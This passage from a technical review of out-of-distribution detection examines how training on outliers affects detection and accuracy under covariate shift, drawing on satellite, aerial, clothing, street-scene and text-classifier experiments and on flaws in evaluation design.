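| Green / blue / red | 17.7% | 26.8% |

The calculation is close on the first two splits. On the green splits it gets the direction right but overstates the failure. Real pictures differ in more than one way, and some differences may help with both red and blue outliers. For example, plants reflect more green light than red or blue, so grass looks darker relative to its surroundings in the red and blue channels. A network that used this cue to recognise red outliers could also recognise blue ones.

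This experiment used only three of the ten bands in LCZ42 patches, so the explanation is testable. If it is right, a network with green as its normal channel should do much better when it is trained on red and blue outliers together and tested on an infrared band.

### Results on aerial photographs

The next table gives the AUROC of DPN-RS on the two aerial datasets, using total evidence as the score. Mutual information gives similar values except on AID's red / blue / green split. The published 53.4% there is probably a misprint, since the other three scores are all about 63.6%.

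| Split | UC Merced | AID |
|---|---|---|
| Red / green / blue | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| Red / blue / green | 67.1% | 63.7% |
| Green / red / blue | 56.7% | 70.6% |
| Green / blue / red | 54.8% | 68.3% |
| Blue / red / green | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| Blue / green / red | 81.4% | 75.9% |

The evidential network, trained without outliers, scored between 50% and 53% on all twelve splits, so it hardly responded to the change of channel. DPN-RS scored higher on every split, though by only four or five points on UC Merced's green splits.

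The one-sided explanation partly fits UC Merced, where the green splits are clearly the worst but stay above 50%. It fails on AID, where the green splits rank third and fourth. Results there depend mostly on which channel is normal, with blue the easiest, then green, then red. Aerial photographs contain far more detail than patches of 32 × 32 pixels, which may give the network more cues that work on both sides of green. The plant cue alone cannot explain the difference, because the satellite images also contain plenty of vegetation.

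On UC Merced, the prior network with the reverse loss classified about 95% of normal images correctly, compared with 86% to 89% for DPN-RS. Its AUROC by total evidence was slightly higher than that of DPN-RS on the green / red / blue split and lower on the other five, by less than six points. An engineer who needs accurate labels might reasonably prefer the reverse-loss network despite its generally weaker detection. Training on outliers cannot alone have caused the lower accuracy of DPN-RS, since the evidential network was no more accurate.

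### Does similarity between bands decide?

Gawlikowski and colleagues explain the channel results by how similar the bands are. They observe that blue is the easiest channel to separate from the other two, and that on LCZ42, training with outliers from a band closer to the normal one leads to better separation.

The LCZ42 figures agree with the second observation when red or blue is normal. With red as the normal channel, training on green outliers gave 95.5% and training on blue ones gave 82.3%. But there are only three channels, so training on the closer one leaves the more distant one for the test. An easier test could produce the same difference, as with water and non-urban land in the class splits. In the one-dimensional example, the results would come out in this order even though the distance of the training outliers does not affect the ranking.

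Similarity between bands cannot alone explain an AUROC of 26.8% on the green splits. A detector that could not tell two bands apart would score 50%. A score of 26.8% means that the detector usually ranks outliers as more normal than inliers, so the direction in which a band differs must matter as well as the distance.

They also conclude that a change of sensor is easier to detect in low-resolution images than in high-resolution ones. This is true of the four LCZ42 splits with red or blue as the normal channel, but DPN-RS had its worst results in the study on the other two.

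### Withheld regions

For the region experiments, Gawlikowski and colleagues divided the cities in LCZ42 into three groups:

- Group 1 covers Europe and North America, with relatively few high-rise buildings. It also includes Melbourne.
- Group 2 covers China and Japan, with many high-rise buildings.
- Group 3 covers South America, Africa and the Middle East, with many crowded, irregular settlements. It also includes Islamabad and Dhaka.

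They ran all six splits with every land-cover class, then with only the urban classes, and then with only the non-urban ones. The table gives the AUROC by total evidence.

| Split | DPN-RS, all classes | DPN-RS, urban | DPN-RS, non-urban | Evidential network, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 68.5% |
| 1 / 3 / 2 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 92.2% | 69.7% |
| 2 / 1 / 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
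| 2 / 3 / 1 | 80.9% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| 3 / 1 / 2 | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 / 2 / 1 | 91.0% | 94.7% | 89.8% | 69.7% |

DPN-RS beat the evidential network in all 18 comparisons, by 4 to 38 points. No group behaves like green in the satellite channel splits, where both results were poor. This is plausible if regions differ in many ways, such as street layout, building height, vegetation and soil, so that no group lies clearly between the other two. Each group also contains about a dozen cities, which makes its images more varied than a single colour band.

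The split 1 / 3 / 2 is closest to Gawlikowski and colleagues' example of European normal data, African training outliers and Asian test cities. Its AUROC of 85.8% is 16 points above the evidential network's, so the training outliers helped considerably. But the detector still ranks about one in seven pairs of normal and outlier samples in the wrong order, which is well short of handling every outlier.

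These splits combine covariate shift with differences in class frequency. If high-rise districts are common in one group and rare in another, a detector can separate the regions partly by how often each class appears. Restricting the data to urban classes does not remove this cue, because the ten urban classes include several building heights. The 2021 paper also discusses the effect of classes, such as water, that occur in both the normal data and the outliers. Open water looks much the same on every coast, so the network has to accept it in one region and flag it in another. Leaving out water and the other non-urban classes raised the best result from 96.8% to 98.4% but lowered some of the others.

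#### A more diverse group of outliers

The weakest region result for all three sets of classes came from 2 / 3 / 1. Gawlikowski and colleagues take this as a sign that group 3 is more diverse than the other two, so that a boundary learned with group 3 as outliers detects group 1 less well. This interpretation runs against the experiments on broad outliers, in which more varied training outliers generally improved detection.

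The evidential network's results give some idea of how hard each test is. With group 2 as normal data, the network scored 66.0% on group 3 and 63.6% on group 1, a difference of about two points. DPN-RS's scores on the same two tests differed by 14 points, so the choice of training outliers probably mattered. It is much less certain that diversity was the reason, because the study does not measure diversity.

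The pattern was reversed when group 1 was the normal data. Training on outliers from group 3 and testing on group 2 gave 88.3% on urban classes and 92.2% on non-urban ones, compared with 80.8% and 83.8% when training on group 2 and testing on group 3. If group 3's diversity made it a poor source of training outliers, we would expect training on it to give the lower scores here too.

Overlap could explain the weak result better than diversity does. Group 3 includes São Paulo and Caracas, whose high-rise districts may resemble those of China and Japan. Where outliers look like normal data, the loss pulls the evidence in opposite directions and blurs the boundary. Group 1 may contrast more clearly with group 2. A varied set of outliers can still cover the wrong part of the range. The theoretical result favouring diversity does not apply here because neither group of cities contains the other.

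#### Accuracy in unfamiliar regions

Flagging images from a new region makes sense only if the classifier is unreliable there. With all classes, the evidential network correctly classified 88% to 94% of normal images but only 42% to 54% of images from outside its regions, so a user would want a warning.

DPN-RS was less accurate still in unfamiliar regions, at 26% to 45%, although it was slightly more accurate than the evidential network on normal images. It was trained to be uncertain about images from elsewhere, which seems to have made its predictions less accurate as well as less confident. This is acceptable if the system discards every flagged image, but it matters more if someone hopes to use the labels for unfamiliar images that the detector fails to flag.

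### Real changes of camera and sensor

A more realistic test keeps the subject and framing fixed and changes how the picture is physically taken. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 new photographs of them. They varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, and switched the room's lamps on and off. They acknowledge that photographs of a screen do not reproduce how light falls on solid objects.

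EfficientNet-B0, a small network, classified 88.1% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the new photographs averaged only 58.1% across the manual settings in the test set, and reached 83.8% with the best setting. Some of the new photographs therefore remained easy to classify, while others had lost most of their visible detail.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors that need no outliers. The new photographs' outlier scores were spread over the whole range between those of normal images and those of texture images, so counting all the photographs as outliers, or all as normal, would produce many errors. They therefore also judged the detectors by whether they accepted the photographs that the classifier labeled correctly and rejected the rest.

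By that definition, the maximum softmax probability did better than ViM, a newer score that combines a network's features with its logits. ViM was the best of the five on new classes, but as the classifier's accuracy approached zero, ViM gave the photographs increasingly normal scores. This resembles the reversed ranking on the green splits, but no training outliers were used here. One-sided outliers are therefore not always the cause of a reversal under a change of sensor.

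Detectors can also react too strongly to harmless changes. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but moved the image by almost 40% in the rankings of ViM and another recent score. The paper also found that modern detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to new classes when both kinds of image are about equally far from the normal data. Distance from the normal data is evidently a poor guide to whether the classifier will get an image wrong.

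#### Sensors in the air and in orbit

In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled 157,674 remote-sensing images from five sources: two sets of colour satellite images, aerial photographs, colour images from multispectral sensors, and infrared images. They trained networks on 94 classes from one satellite collection, then tested them on the other sources, which contain both familiar and new classes.

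Detection performance dropped by about 20% to 30% when the new images were of the same type but differed in angle, height, resolution or time, and by 30% to 40% when the sensor type changed. The detectors often flagged familiar classes as outliers, which is an error in this benchmark but would be a success in a channel split. Both sets of figures still show that the sensor strongly affects the outlier score.

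A flag is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that standard detectors typically fail to distinguish covariate shifts from new classes. An operator would respond differently to the two, because a covariate shift such as a new sensor may call for recalibration or retraining, while a new class requires a new label.

Changing the dataset can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the classes stay the same. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on UC Merced images from the classes the two collections share. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six scores that use no outliers had AUROCs between 71% and 77% on individual images, similar to DPN-RS's on many of the aerial channel splits. The collections differ in location and processing as well as sensor, so these results cannot be attributed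 to the sensor alone.

Almansour and Tonguz got better results by testing groups of 16, 32 or 64 images at once rather than judging each image separately. Their tests compare a group's features with those of a reference set, and one test detected the shift consistently even with groups of 16. This approach suits a change of sensor particularly well because a new camera affects every image it takes, whereas a new class may appear in only one image in the group. However, the published detection rates count only shifted groups, so they do not measure how often the tests raise false alarms.

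Low confidence is not a dependable warning of degraded input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and sensor degradation. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that withholds low-confidence predictions still let almost all predictions through. The paper classes these degradations as near shifts and a distinctly different sensor or region as a far shift. Its experiments did not cover far shifts.

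#### Has anyone tested the one-sided pattern?

None of these studies uses images from one sensor as training outliers and images from another as test outliers. They show that detectors respond erratically to real sensor changes, but neither confirm nor refute the pattern in the green splits. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes a benchmark with suitable data, EarthShift, which pairs datasets from different sensors, regions, periods and sources. But according to Lehmann and colleagues, EarthShift reports only accuracy.

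A controlled test could borrow a method from *CARL* (2025), which develops image models that work across cameras. The method simulates six cameras viewing the same scene by applying different filters to hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths. *CARL* uses the simulated images to measure robustness, but they could also be used to test detection. An experimenter could place the normal camera's filters in the middle of the spectrum, train with outliers from cameras with longer wavelengths, and test on cameras with shorter ones. If one-sided training caused the failure on the green splits, the AUROC should also fall below 50% in this test, and adding a training camera with shorter wavelengths should restore it.

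## Whether training on outliers helps with shifts it did not include

In the green channel splits tested by Gawlikowski and colleagues, DPN-RS ranked the test outliers as more normal than the normal images. This contradicts their claim that a trained Dirichlet prior network works on any outliers, even those from a completely different distribution than its training outliers. Supporters of broad outliers claim only that cues learned from a varied collection usually carry over, as they did in many of the 2018 outlier exposure experiments. Critics reply that a detector mostly learns to recognise things like its training outliers. Tests are most useful for settling this when the later inputs differ from the training outliers in a known way.

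### An extra class for everything else

Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for outliers that contained cups and skyscrapers. They used the remaining CIFAR-100 classes as test outliers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the outlier class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the in-distribution classes. A hamster's fur and small round body make it look more like a porcupine than like anything else in the training data.

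Supporters of broad outlier collections would expect one as narrow as two classes to fail. The experiment shows that labelling a class "other" does not make it represent everything else, but it does not show that a larger collection would also fail. The measure of closeness is also rough, because it compares the classes using a language model's representations. In CIFAR-100, "mouse" means the animal, but the word also names a computer device, so part of its measured closeness to the normal classes may come from the wrong meaning.

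Li and colleagues conclude that an added outlier class works only if its examples represent the outliers that will come later. They consider this unrealistic in many cases, such as self-driving cars, where each outlier is different.

### The bias from labelled anomalies

Engineers often have a few recorded faults, frauds or attacks, and it seems wasteful not to train on them. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compares detectors trained with such anomalies to detectors trained on normal data alone. It fixes the false alarm rate at 1 − q, for example 5%, and examines how the share of anomalies caught changes.

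Let F₀ be the cumulative distribution function of a detector's scores on normal data, and F_a the same function for anomalies. The threshold is then F₀⁻¹(q), and the detector catches a share 1 − F_a(F₀⁻¹(q)) of the anomalies. With primes for the detector trained on anomalies, the relative scoring bias is:

ξ = F_a(F₀⁻¹(q)) − F′_a(F′₀⁻¹(q))

A positive ξ means the labelled anomalies helped. In the one-dimensional example, a detector that ranks inputs by |x| has a threshold of 1.96 and catches 85% of outliers from N(3,1). A detector trained on those outliers has a threshold of 1.645 and catches 91%, so ξ is 6 points. For outliers from N(−3,1), the first detector still catches 85% and the second almost none, so ξ is −85 points.

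Ye and colleagues prove how many validation examples are enough to estimate ξ. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the number grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among the examples. The theorem assumes that the score distributions change smoothly, and its bound is very conservative. For an error of five points, 95% confidence and 10% anomalies, the first of the bound's two terms alone comes to about five million examples, whereas the estimates were already converging in simulations with up to 10,000 normal examples. A more serious limit for an engineer is that the estimate requires anomalies of the kind the detector will meet. The theorem does not give the sign of ξ for a kind that nobody has collected.

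#### Shirts, sneakers and boots

The main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 6,000 images of tops as the normal training data. The baseline, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place normal images close to a central point and scores an input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre. For these anomalies, Ye and colleagues used 600 images of a single class, either shirts or sneakers, and in a further experiment a mixture of both. The table shows the average share of each class detected at a false alarm rate of 5%.

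| Test class | No anomalies in training | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |

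Training on shirts, which look much like tops, greatly improved detection of coats and pullovers but reduced the share of boots caught from 92% to 29%. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of footwear and bags and left detection of most other classes unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to the normal data forces large changes in the scoring function, which then affect other anomalies unevenly.

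This complicates the case for targeted outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues found that generated near outliers also improved detection of far ones, but their generator was trained on images of a hundred classes. A single class of near outliers leaves most of the boundary unconstrained.

Training on a mix of shirts and sneakers restored detection of every class except trousers. Ye and colleagues attribute this to trousers being relatively unlike both. Their own distances between classes fit this explanation poorly, since boots are slightly further than trousers from the nearest training class, yet the detector caught 95% of boots. Anomalies far from the training class were not always detected either. A different detector trained on sneakers caught only 11% of trousers, although that figure varied a lot between runs.

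The pattern was similar for attacks on mobile-phone spectrum. Training on one narrowband attack raised detection of both narrowband attacks from almost nothing to at least 93%, but lowered detection of the two wideband attacks from 99% to 38% and 50%. After training on a wideband attack, detection of the narrowband attacks was still only 3% and 6%.

Results on satellite data were better. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training on red soil improved Deep SAD's detection of every other class. Detection of soil with vegetation stubble, for example, rose from 40% to 76%. Training instead on damp grey soil, which is closer to the normal class, lowered detection of stubble to 19%.

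#### Real anomalies or a broad collection?

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) compares training on a narrow set of real anomalies with ordinary outlier exposure. The images are coloured handwritten digits, and a digit is normal if it is red or a one. A binary classifier trained with outlier exposure separated normal digits from anomalies with an AUROC of 98%. When it was trained on only the blue anomalies instead, the AUROC fell to 75%. The blue digits were closer to the test anomalies than the outlier exposure images were, but training on them did not teach the classifier to treat a cyan five or a yellow eight as abnormal. For detecting every kind of anomaly, the variety of the training outliers mattered more here than whether they were real anomalies.

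Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, explain the failure with a medical example. Suppose the normal data are healthy patients' blood pressures, and the known anomalies are those of patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among the healthy patients but even rarer among the known anomalies, so a classifier that compares the densities of the two groups labels it healthy.

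Their remedy is to add synthetic anomalies spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs. The anomaly class then has nonzero density throughout that range, so a region where normal data are rare counts as abnormal even if no known anomaly lies there. In the one-dimensional example, if half the training outliers come from N(3,1) and half are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the ideal detector's AUROC on outliers from N(−3,1) rises from 1.7% to about 94%. Its AUROC on outliers from N(3,1) falls only from 98.3% to about 97.8%.

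Lau and colleagues also show that the even spread can make the ideal output change smoothly between normal data and anomalies. This lets them prove that a suitable neural network approaches the best possible classifier as the amount of data grows. They report consistent gains on five datasets. Images are harder because an even spread over pixel values is random noise, which did not work as training outliers in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests.

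### Familiar objects that look different

Training on outliers can also change how a classifier treats inputs it should recognise. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with outlier exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, a set of photographs from 597 ImageNet categories. They set the outlier weight to 0.5, used two outliers for every normal image, and averaged the results over three runs.

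Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six sets of new classes tested, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under covariate shift, the exposed network was over 10% less accurate at classification than the ordinary one. The shifted images were two other collections of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and CIFAR-10 images altered in 15 ways, including blur, fog and JPEG compression. The exposed network was also less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

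#### Why the loss has this effect

Under outlier exposure, the ideal output approaches the uniform distribution wherever outliers are much more common than normal data. For example, if CIFAR-10 contains hardly any foggy pictures and the outlier collection contains many, the ideal output for a photograph of a dog in fog is nearly uniform.

Suppose the outliers are 100 times as dense as the normal data at that point. With ten classes and an outlier weight of 0.5, the ideal network gives "dog" a probability of 0.118 and every other class 0.098. "Dog" is still the most probable class, so in theory the network loses confidence but keeps its accuracy. In practice, the gap is so small that minor errors can change the order. Training also does little to preserve the gap, because a completely uniform output would raise the average loss at that point by only about 0.002, from a minimum of about 2.30.

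Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derive a lower bound on the classification loss under covariate shift:

Loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · E[detection loss − log K]^(1/2) − 2d

Here C is a constant for the given data and type of network, and K is the number of classes. The detection loss is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on new classes. Its minimum is log K, so the closer a detector gets to that minimum, the higher the bound on its classification loss. The last term, d, measures how differently networks of this type can behave on new classes and on shifted inputs. If d is small, a network that is uncertain about one group must be uncertain about the other.

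The bound explains a loss of confidence better than a loss of accuracy, because cross-entropy can be high even when every top label is right. It also depends on d being small. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because new classes are so diverse that some will resemble shifted images of known ones. But a flexible network may be able to treat the two groups very differently, which would make d large and the bound weak.

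#### How large is the cost?

They measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers on ordinary test images and on copies with added random noise. The training outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the share of outliers missed, averaged over six sets, at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | Outliers missed |
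|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy loss | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Dirichlet prior network | 95.7% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| SCONE | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by almost 15 points on noisy images and hardly at all on ordinary ones, so an engineer who checked only the usual test set would not notice the drop. The size of the drop also depended on the data. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data and the other 800 as training outliers, exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.1 points, but the share of outliers missed fell only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

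Giving outliers less weight in the outlier exposure loss partly avoids this drawback. Zhang and colleagues varied that weight in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10.

| Outlier weight | Errors on noisy images | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

The smallest non-zero weight gave about nine tenths of the improvement in detection, with less than half of the harm to performance on noisy images. The usual weight of 0.5 therefore looks like a poor choice for anyone who cares about noisy images. The error rates in this table are lower than the main results would suggest, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so only comparisons within the table are safe.

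### Keeping both abilities

SCONE, an earlier attempt to balance detection and robustness, learns from unlabelled deployment data. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it kept its accuracy on noisy images (56.7%) but missed 47.6% of outliers, compared with 22.3% for ordinary outlier exposure.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a compromise is unnecessary, because a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution can express doubt about an input by lowering its total evidence, without flattening its class probabilities. Their method, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), uses this freedom to fine-tune an existing classifier:

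1. Keep training the classifier on its labelled data.
2. On each training outlier, raise the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution by at least a set margin above its original value.
3. Penalise any change in the class probabilities that the original classifier gave that outlier.

DUL matched the ordinary classifier on noisy images and missed slightly fewer outliers than outlier exposure. A further test by Zhang and colleagues supports the explanation. When they added the third step to ordinary outlier exposure, accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.4%, but the share of outliers missed rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier exposure works by flattening the probabilities, so it cannot work if they have to stay the same. Adding the same step to the energy loss, which can change the total evidence instead, brought accuracy to 87.5% and left the share missed at 6.2%.

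DPN-RS has the same freedom, but its loss removes it by also training the network to predict uniform class probabilities on outliers. This may be why DPN-RS was less accurate than the evidential network on cities outside its training regions.

DUL's accuracy on noisy images, however, includes correct labels on images the detector would flag. Those labels are of no use to a system that discards every flagged image. The main results also use random noise as the only covariate shift, which is much simpler than a change of camera or continent.

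#### Should a classifier handle every covariate shift?

Anthony and colleagues argue that robustness to covariate shift is not always the right goal, because such a shift can make the classifier's task ill-posed even when the set of labels has not changed. If an artefact hides the part of a skin lesion that a diagnosis depends on, the system should flag the image rather than label it confidently. They accept that covariate shifts range from harmless to disabling, and that no universal line separates the harmless from the disabling.

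Baek and colleagues report that a few earlier studies counted all covariate-shifted inputs as normal, some counted all of them as outliers, and more recent ones decide case by case, for instance by whether the model's prediction is right. Li and colleagues recommend choosing deliberately between recognising shifted inputs and detecting them. They note that engineers design image networks to give the same answer when an image shifts slightly, which makes the network's output an odd thing to use for detecting a shift.

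The 15-point loss on noisy images is therefore a clear problem for a camera that has to work at dusk, but it matters less for a system that would send every noisy image to a person anyway.

### Objects pasted into street scenes

Driving systems often label every pixel of a street scene, and an anomaly detector should mark the pixels of anything unfamiliar, such as a sofa on the road. Real examples are rare, so researchers make artificial ones. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) cuts objects out of COCO, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and pastes them into Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes. The network learns to assign the pasted pixels to an extra class.

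Earlier work had used whole COCO photographs as outliers. The 2021 paper argues that training on these images can be unstable because they usually contain only anomalous pixels, and that it can make the network worse at labelling ordinary pixels because the images lack the surrounding street. Pasting an object into a street scene solves both problems, and changing the object's size and position gives an almost unlimited supply of new images.

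Researchers still paste objects into training images. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) blends COCO objects into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, on the grounds that varied objects help the detector generalise to real ones. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes pasting as a common strategy but proposes a detector that needs no such training.

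#### The object or the pasting?

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that objects pasted into a scene often have an unnatural orientation and mismatched lighting, which gives detectors a cue that real anomalies lack. To avoid this, it places three-dimensional models of objects inside a simulated driving environment, so that they share the scene's lighting.

The risk that a network learns to detect the edge of a pasted patch is easiest to see when the pasted content is itself normal. *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (2023) cuts patches from ordinary street scenes and pastes them at random, on the theory that normal scenery becomes anomalous in the wrong place. This is true of a piece of car in the sky, but a piece of road pasted onto a road still looks normal. If the training labels call it anomalous, the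 network can learn little from it except the patch's edge. The paper found that such patches made detection worse, so it splits each pasted area by the current anomaly scores and ignores the pixels that look normal.

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) offers a way to tell the two cues apart. It uses an image generator to add 25 kinds of unexpected object to street scenes, including suitcases, llamas and crocodiles, and adds familiar classes such as people, cars and buses in the same way. A detector that has learned to recognise anomalies should mark an added crocodile but not an added car, whereas one that has learned to spot inserted objects will mark both.

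In the 2026 street-scene experiment with painted outliers, detection mostly carried over to kinds of object left out of training. But those objects were inserted in the same way as the training ones, so the result doesn't show how much the detector relied on traces of the painting. Networks have readily used resizing traces and noise patterns elsewhere, so a good result on pasted test objects is weak evidence that a detector will work on real ones.

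### Language models

Text classifiers can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its normal data, drawn from varied sources such as fiction and conversations. They tried four scores based on its output, without training on outliers. The table gives the range of outliers missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs.

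| Test text | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| Pairs based on image captions (SNLI) | 95.0–95.7% |
| Questions paired with Wikipedia sentences (QNLI) | 82.6–88.4% |

A detector that gave random scores would miss 95%, so BART's scores contained no useful information about the captions at that threshold. However, the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so they are a covariate shift, and accepting them is right if BART labels them correctly. Accepting the question pairs is a clearer failure, because the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and none of BART's labels covers that.

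Training on outliers might correct this. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, another language model, in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*. They found that the total evidence of evidential networks trained without outliers partly reflected confusion between known classes. This problem was weak or absent in Dirichlet prior networks, which are trained with outliers. In 2018, replacing Wikipedia with books as the training outliers hardly changed how well a film-review classifier detected other text, which suggests that cues carry over between kinds of ordinary prose. Neither result shows what happens with a category of text unlike any of the training outliers. Testing that would require withholding whole categories, as Ye and colleagues did with clothing.

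### Where exposure helped, did nothing or did harm

The next table sorts cases by how training on outliers affected results on later inputs of a different kind. The rows use different measures, so only the direction and rough size of each change are comparable.

| Effect | Normal data | Training outliers | Later inputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | House numbers | Varied web photographs | Emojis and icons | False alarms: 11.4% to 0.3% |
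| Carried over | Tops | Sneakers | Sandals | Caught: 30% to 99% |
| Carried over | Very damp grey soil | Red soil | Soil with stubble | Caught: 40% to 76% |
| Nothing | Kinds of scene | Photographs, mostly of objects | Other kinds of scene | False alarms: 87.3% to 87.5% |
| Nothing | Tops | Sneakers | Coats | Caught: 14% to 13% |
| Harm | Tops | Shirts | Boots | Caught: 92% to 29% |
| Harm | Normal phone signals | Narrowband attack | Wideband attack | Caught: 99% to 50% |
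| Harm | CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet photographs | Noisy CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy: 87.4% to 72.6% |

Exposure did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits, and it made detection worse on the green channel splits. It helped with new outliers when they differed from the normal data in much the same way as the training outliers did. Training on sneakers helped with sandals, which are also shoes, and training on web photographs helped with emojis when the normal data were house numbers. Training on sneakers did not help a detector tell coats from tops, because those differ in other ways.

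The worst drops in detection came from training on narrow outliers (a single class, attack or colour channel), and they mostly affected anomalies that a detector trained on normal data alone already caught. Detection of boots could fall by 92 points, but detection of coats by only 14. The loss of accuracy on noisy images is different because it came from a broad collection of outliers. More variety might not prevent it, since a broader collection is also more likely to contain images that resemble degraded pictures of familiar things.

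## How the test design can hide or expose a failure

The detector trained on shirts caught 92% of coats but only 29% of boots, so a researcher who tested it only on coats would have reported a success. Researchers have made such failures easy to miss in other ways too, by tuning detectors on the test outliers, training them on the same kinds of object as those outliers, counting normal images as outliers, and averaging bad results with good ones.

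### Settings tuned on the test outliers

Most detectors have settings that someone must choose. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, has two: a temperature that divides the logits, and the size of a small change it makes to each image before scoring it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Liang and colleagues tailored these settings to each set of test outliers, and Lee and colleagues tailored their classifier and GAN in the same way. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) describes tailoring to the test outliers as common practice at the time.

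Tuning even one yes-or-no setting separately for each test can hide a complete failure. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the setting decides whether high or low values count as unusual. If a researcher tunes it for each test, the detector reaches an AUROC of 98.3% both on outliers around 3 and on outliers around −3. If the researcher tunes it only on the outliers around 3, the AUROC around −3 is 1.7%. Real networks have a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues found that the feature dimensions best suited to one set of outliers made detection of others worse.

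Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with separate validation and test outliers:

1. Train a network on the in-distribution data.
2. Use one outlier dataset to choose the detector's threshold and other settings, or to train the detector if it learns from outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on equal numbers of new normal images and images from a different outlier dataset.
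4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues ran the conventional test on 46 pairs of datasets and a new test, which adds a third dataset the detector has not seen, on 308 triplets. A binary classifier trained to separate normal data from outliers was almost perfect on the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on an unseen one, where guessing would give 50%. The conventional test generally overrated the most flexible methods most. ODIN was the best method on larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy there stayed below 80%.

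Low accuracy can mean that the detector ranks the new outliers badly, or that it ranks them well but uses a threshold that suited only the validation outliers. Reporting the AUROC as well would show which happened.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues choose settings on one fixed set of validation outliers, whose categories do not appear in the test. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories. But the test outliers include the remaining Tiny ImageNet categories, so a setting could still suit how that dataset's images were cropped and shrunk.

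### Different images of the same things

Before training on 80 Million Tiny Images, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. This kept the test images out of training but probably left in many photographs of bottles, apples and other CIFAR-100 objects, because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images. Tamang and colleagues instead used 300,000 images from the same collection, so the same concern applies.

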